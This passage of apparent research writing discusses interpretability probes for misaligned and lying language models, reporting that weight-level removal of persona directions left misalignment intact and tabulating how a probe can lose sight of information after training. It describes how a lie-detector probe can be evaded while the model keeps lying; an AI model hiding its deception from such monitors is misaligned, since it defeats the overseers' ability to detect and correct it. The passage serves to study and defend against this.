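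Nadaf's experiments did not train against a probe, but they also show that an intervention can remove a pattern from the place where researchers look for it and leave the behaviour intact. Removing the persona directions from the weight updates instead of the representations left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without any removal. Editing the weights after fine-tuning also failed. In the most precise attempt, misalignment returned at the same steering strength as before the edit, and about 97% of the structure that carried it had re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared.

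A fresh probe, fitted after training and tested on new matched pairs, can distinguish some of these cases:

| Original probe | Fresh probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Separation grows | Separation grows | The distinction is wider |
| Separation grows | No change | The representation turned towards the original probe |
| Separation shrinks | No change | The information moved out of the original probe's view |
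| Separation shrinks | Separation shrinks | The distinction is weaker, or a linear probe can no longer read it |

For a lie detector, the third row is the most dangerous outcome, because the model keeps lying but the detector stops flagging it. Developers can guard against this by keeping one set of probes out of training and by checking the model's statements against known facts.
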